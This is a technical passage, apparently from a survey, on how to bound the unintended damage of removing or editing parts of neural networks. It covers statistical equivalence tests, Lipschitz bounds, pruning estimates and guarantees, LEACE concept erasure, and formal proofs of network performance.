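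The formula is meant to give an edit with no true effect an 80% chance of passing, and it does so when the test limits only losses. Full equivalence also requires a limit on gains, which lowers the chance of passing both tests to about 60%. Raising it back to 80% takes about 39% more questions.

A developer who chooses the tolerance after seeing the results can always choose one that the edit meets. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on tool-using language models, labels its equivalence result exploratory for this reason. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest tolerance that its data would support, so readers can judge whether it is small enough. In the example with 1,000 questions, that tolerance would be 1.04 points for losses.

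### Many behaviours at once

A panel of 100 behaviours produces 100 upper limits, and if each has 95% confidence, about five will typically be too low. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of limits, so each must hold with 99.95% confidence. The multiplier then rises from 1.645 to 3.29, and the limit of 1.04 points rises to 2.1. For a test with no failures, the limit of 3/n becomes 7.6/n.

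A developer who releases the model only if it passes all 100 tests does not need this correction. If the edit has caused an unacceptable loss on some behaviour, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing the test of that behaviour, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all 100. But models with harmless edits will often fail too. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it has almost no chance of passing all 100. Each test therefore needs many more questions.

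### When use differs from the test

These limits apply only to inputs like the tested ones. Suppose a test without failures limits the failure rate to 0.3%. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most 3%. The test provides no limit if users send a kind of prompt it never included, or if attackers search for inputs on which the model fails.

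A limit on the damage can fail just because the inputs are noisy. Hooker and colleagues tested pruned image classifiers, which lost far more accuracy on speckled photographs than on ordinary ones. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) likewise argues that conventional pruning can be especially harmful when the test data are corrupted.

### A neuron that writes straight to the output

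Limits derived from the weights can cover inputs that nobody tested. The simplest case is a neuron whose activation a adds a × vₖ directly to the model's score for each token k. Zeroing the neuron removes exactly that amount from each score. Since shifting all the scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, the log-probability of any token changes by at most

a × (largest v − smallest v).

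If the activation a never exceeds 2 and the output weights run from −0.05 to 0.10, a range of 0.15, the limit is 2 × 0.15, or 0.30 nats. No token's probability can then rise or fall by more than a factor of 1.35 on any input. But if 2 is only the highest activation seen in tests, an unusual input could exceed it. In most language models, the limit must also allow for the final normalisation step, which rescales what remains after the removal.

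Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, use a similar calculation for the last matrix of weights, which converts activations into token scores. They look for weights that can be set to zero or reversed in sign, in any combination, without closing the gap between the top token and any other. In an experiment on GPT-2 where this matrix used only two weight values, they found 50,623 weights whose signs could be flipped in any combination without changing any prediction in 23,735 contexts.

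For larger models, they combined this calculation with sampling. In OLMoE-1B-7B, they selected 27,550 weights and checked 8,192 new pieces of text. With one storage format for the model's working memory, some permitted combination might have changed a prediction on only four of these texts, which limits the risk on similar text to 0.22%. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the limits for 21,874 weights were 0.12% and 0.29%, depending on the storage format.

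These limits apply to weights chosen because changing them has little effect. A developer who wants to stop a behaviour starts with a unit that affects it, and would have to show that removing the unit leaves predictions on the retain set unchanged. The method also applies only to the last step of the network.

### Through deeper layers

Removing a unit that feeds into later layers changes their input, and those layers can amplify the change. A function has a *Lipschitz bound* of K if moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most K times that distance. Multiplying the bounds of successive layers gives a bound for all of them together. If each of 24 layers has a bound of 2, the combined bound allows a change of 0.01 to grow to about 168,000, even if the change shrinks on every real input.

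Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of transformers during training to keep this product small (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*). A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the ordinary model, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. The network operated far from this worst case, as its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

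Measuring each layer's amplification near real activations gives smaller numbers than taking the worst case over all possible activations. *T3C* (2026), a method for compressing networks, multiplies the size of the change at each layer by an estimate of how much the rest of the network can amplify it, then adds up the results. The total is an upper limit only if none of those estimates is too low.

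Developers cannot avoid the problem by removing only units that look unimportant in early layers. *EntroPrefill* (2026), which is about removing parts of a prompt rather than parts of a network, proves that a part can receive almost no attention in the early layers and still greatly affect the output. The proof constructs networks whose later layers use the information in that part. It does not rule out a useful limit on the damage for a particular model whose later weights are known.

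### Estimates from pruning

Pruning researchers often estimate the damage from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. For small changes δ to the weights,

change in loss ≈ slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ².

*Optimal Brain Damage*, a pruning method from 1989, assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 should then add ½ × 2 × 0.1², or 0.01 nats, to the loss. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026), which compresses language models, still builds on this assumption.

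The assumption that the slope is zero is less suitable for collateral loss. Training minimises the *average* loss over all its data, and at that minimum the slopes for individual behaviours can be large as long as they cancel. Removing a weight might improve the loss on poetry and worsen it on chemistry by the same amount, and the estimate would include neither change. A developer therefore needs a separate slope and curvature for each behaviour in the panel.

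Removing several weights at once adds interaction terms. If two weights of 0.1 each have a curvature of 2, removing either one adds 0.01 nats to the loss. If their shared curvature is 1.9, removing both adds 0.039 nats, nearly twice the sum of the separate increases. If it is −1.9, removing both adds only 0.001 nats. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives this as a reason why ranking weights one at a time can misjudge the effect of pruning many together.

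An estimate can be turned into an upper limit if the curvature cannot change too quickly. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for removing one component of a weight matrix. If the curvature changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, the usual bound on the error is ρ|δ|³/6. With ρ = 60 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of 0.01 nats could be wrong by up to 0.01 nats, so the true increase is at most 0.02 nats. Finding a reliable ρ for a deep network is hard because it must hold everywhere between the original weights and the edited ones.

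### Provable pruning

In *SiPPing Neural Networks*, Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2019) guarantee that, with a chosen high probability, the pruned network's output on a new input differs from the original network's by at most a chosen fraction ε of the original output's size. The guarantee applies to inputs from the same distribution as a small test batch. They give each weight a *sensitivity*, the largest share it contributed to its neuron's input on any example in the batch. In the simplest case, where all weights and activations are positive, removing a set of weights causes a relative error of at most a constant times the sum of their sensitivities.

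Negative contributions make the limit looser. If a neuron receives +100 and −99, its total input is 1, so a 1% error in each contribution can change the total by as much as 1.99, or 199%. The errors then accumulate through the layers.

Their method applies to fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, while an earlier version handled only fully connected ones. *Data-Independent Neural Pruning via Coresets* (2019) provides a data-independent guarantee for removing whole neurons. All these methods choose what to remove so as to keep the error small, so the same formulas may give a limit too large to be useful for a unit chosen for another reason.

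A small relative error can also change a classifier's answer. If the two scores are 10 and 9.9, the output vector has a length of about 14, so a 5% error can be as large as 0.7. A shift of just over 0.1 in one score is enough to reverse their order.

### Erasing a concept with the least change

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes a concept from a layer's activations so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than one that ignores them. Among all edits that achieve this by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding a constant, this one changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

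The first property holds exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every class, such as French text and all other text. The method therefore needs only averages and correlations. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and only the first has a different average on French text. Projecting out the French direction sets the first neuron to a constant. LEACE instead sets the first neuron's deviation from its average to 0.8 times the second neuron's deviation, which keeps everything about the first neuron that the second one predicts. The average squared change is 0.36 instead of 1.

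The smallest change in activations can still cause a large loss. *LEACE* describes erasing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text. SAL is an earlier erasure method, and the random edit removes the same number of directions.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
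|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

LEACE did much less damage than SAL, but it left Pythia 12B worse at predicting text than a table of token frequencies. Much of this loss probably occurred because the models rely on the erased information, parts of speech, for almost everything they write. Erasing a narrower concept with a single edit did little damage. After the researchers erased gender from the last layer of BERT, a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

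LEACE guarantees erasure with the smallest possible edit in models of up to 30 billion parameters, but it doesn't limit the damage. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a constraint that preserves the covariance between the activations and the labels of one chosen task. It is still unknown whether this limits the loss on that task, and the constraint doesn't protect other tasks.

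After erasure, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, and so may a classifier that is also given the context. Suppose a reading averages +1 for female nurses and male professors, and −1 for male nurses and female professors. If the four groups are equally large, the averages for men and women are both zero, yet the reading reveals gender to anyone who knows the profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each group of a task.

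### Proofs about whole networks

The strongest kind of limit is a proof about the performance of a particular network. Running the network on every possible input would prove its performance, but there are usually far too many inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then worked out how the models did it. Each model attended more to larger numbers and copied the one it attended to most.

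Running the models on all 16.8 million inputs took about 2⁴⁷ operations and gave their exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. A proof that used the models' structure needed about four million times fewer operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Even shorter proofs guaranteed at most about 70%. If a proof guaranteed 95.3% for an edited model whose original accuracy was 99.9%, the edit could have lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points.

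The guarantees weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for anything left unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most damaging values. Small unexplained errors in successive matrices could in principle reinforce one another, so the upper limit can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate such proofs with a *crosscoder*, which resembles an SAE but reconstructs several layers from one set of latents. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful limits for individual MLP layers but none for the whole model. At each layer, the proof multiplies the previous error by that layer's Lipschitz bound and adds new error, partly from features that interact in the same neuron.

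Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, have come closest to proving a limit on ablation damage. They removed neurons or filters from small image networks and used a verification program to prove that the output scores stayed within a set tolerance for every image within a small distance of the test images. They also tested whether results from the usual method, which checks the scores only on sampled images, held for every image within that distance.

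| Dataset | Removals chosen by sampling that held | Time, sampling | Time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The removals backed by proofs kept only slightly more of each network, so the main drawback of the stronger guarantee was that it took more time. The guarantee still covers only images very close to known ones, and it has no obvious equivalent for language, because replacing one word with another is not a small continuous change.

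*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and verified removals have so far worked only on small models. Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of typical behaviour could replace worst-case limits. Such estimates might be practical for larger models, but they would provide no guarantee for the unusual inputs that tests are most likely to miss.
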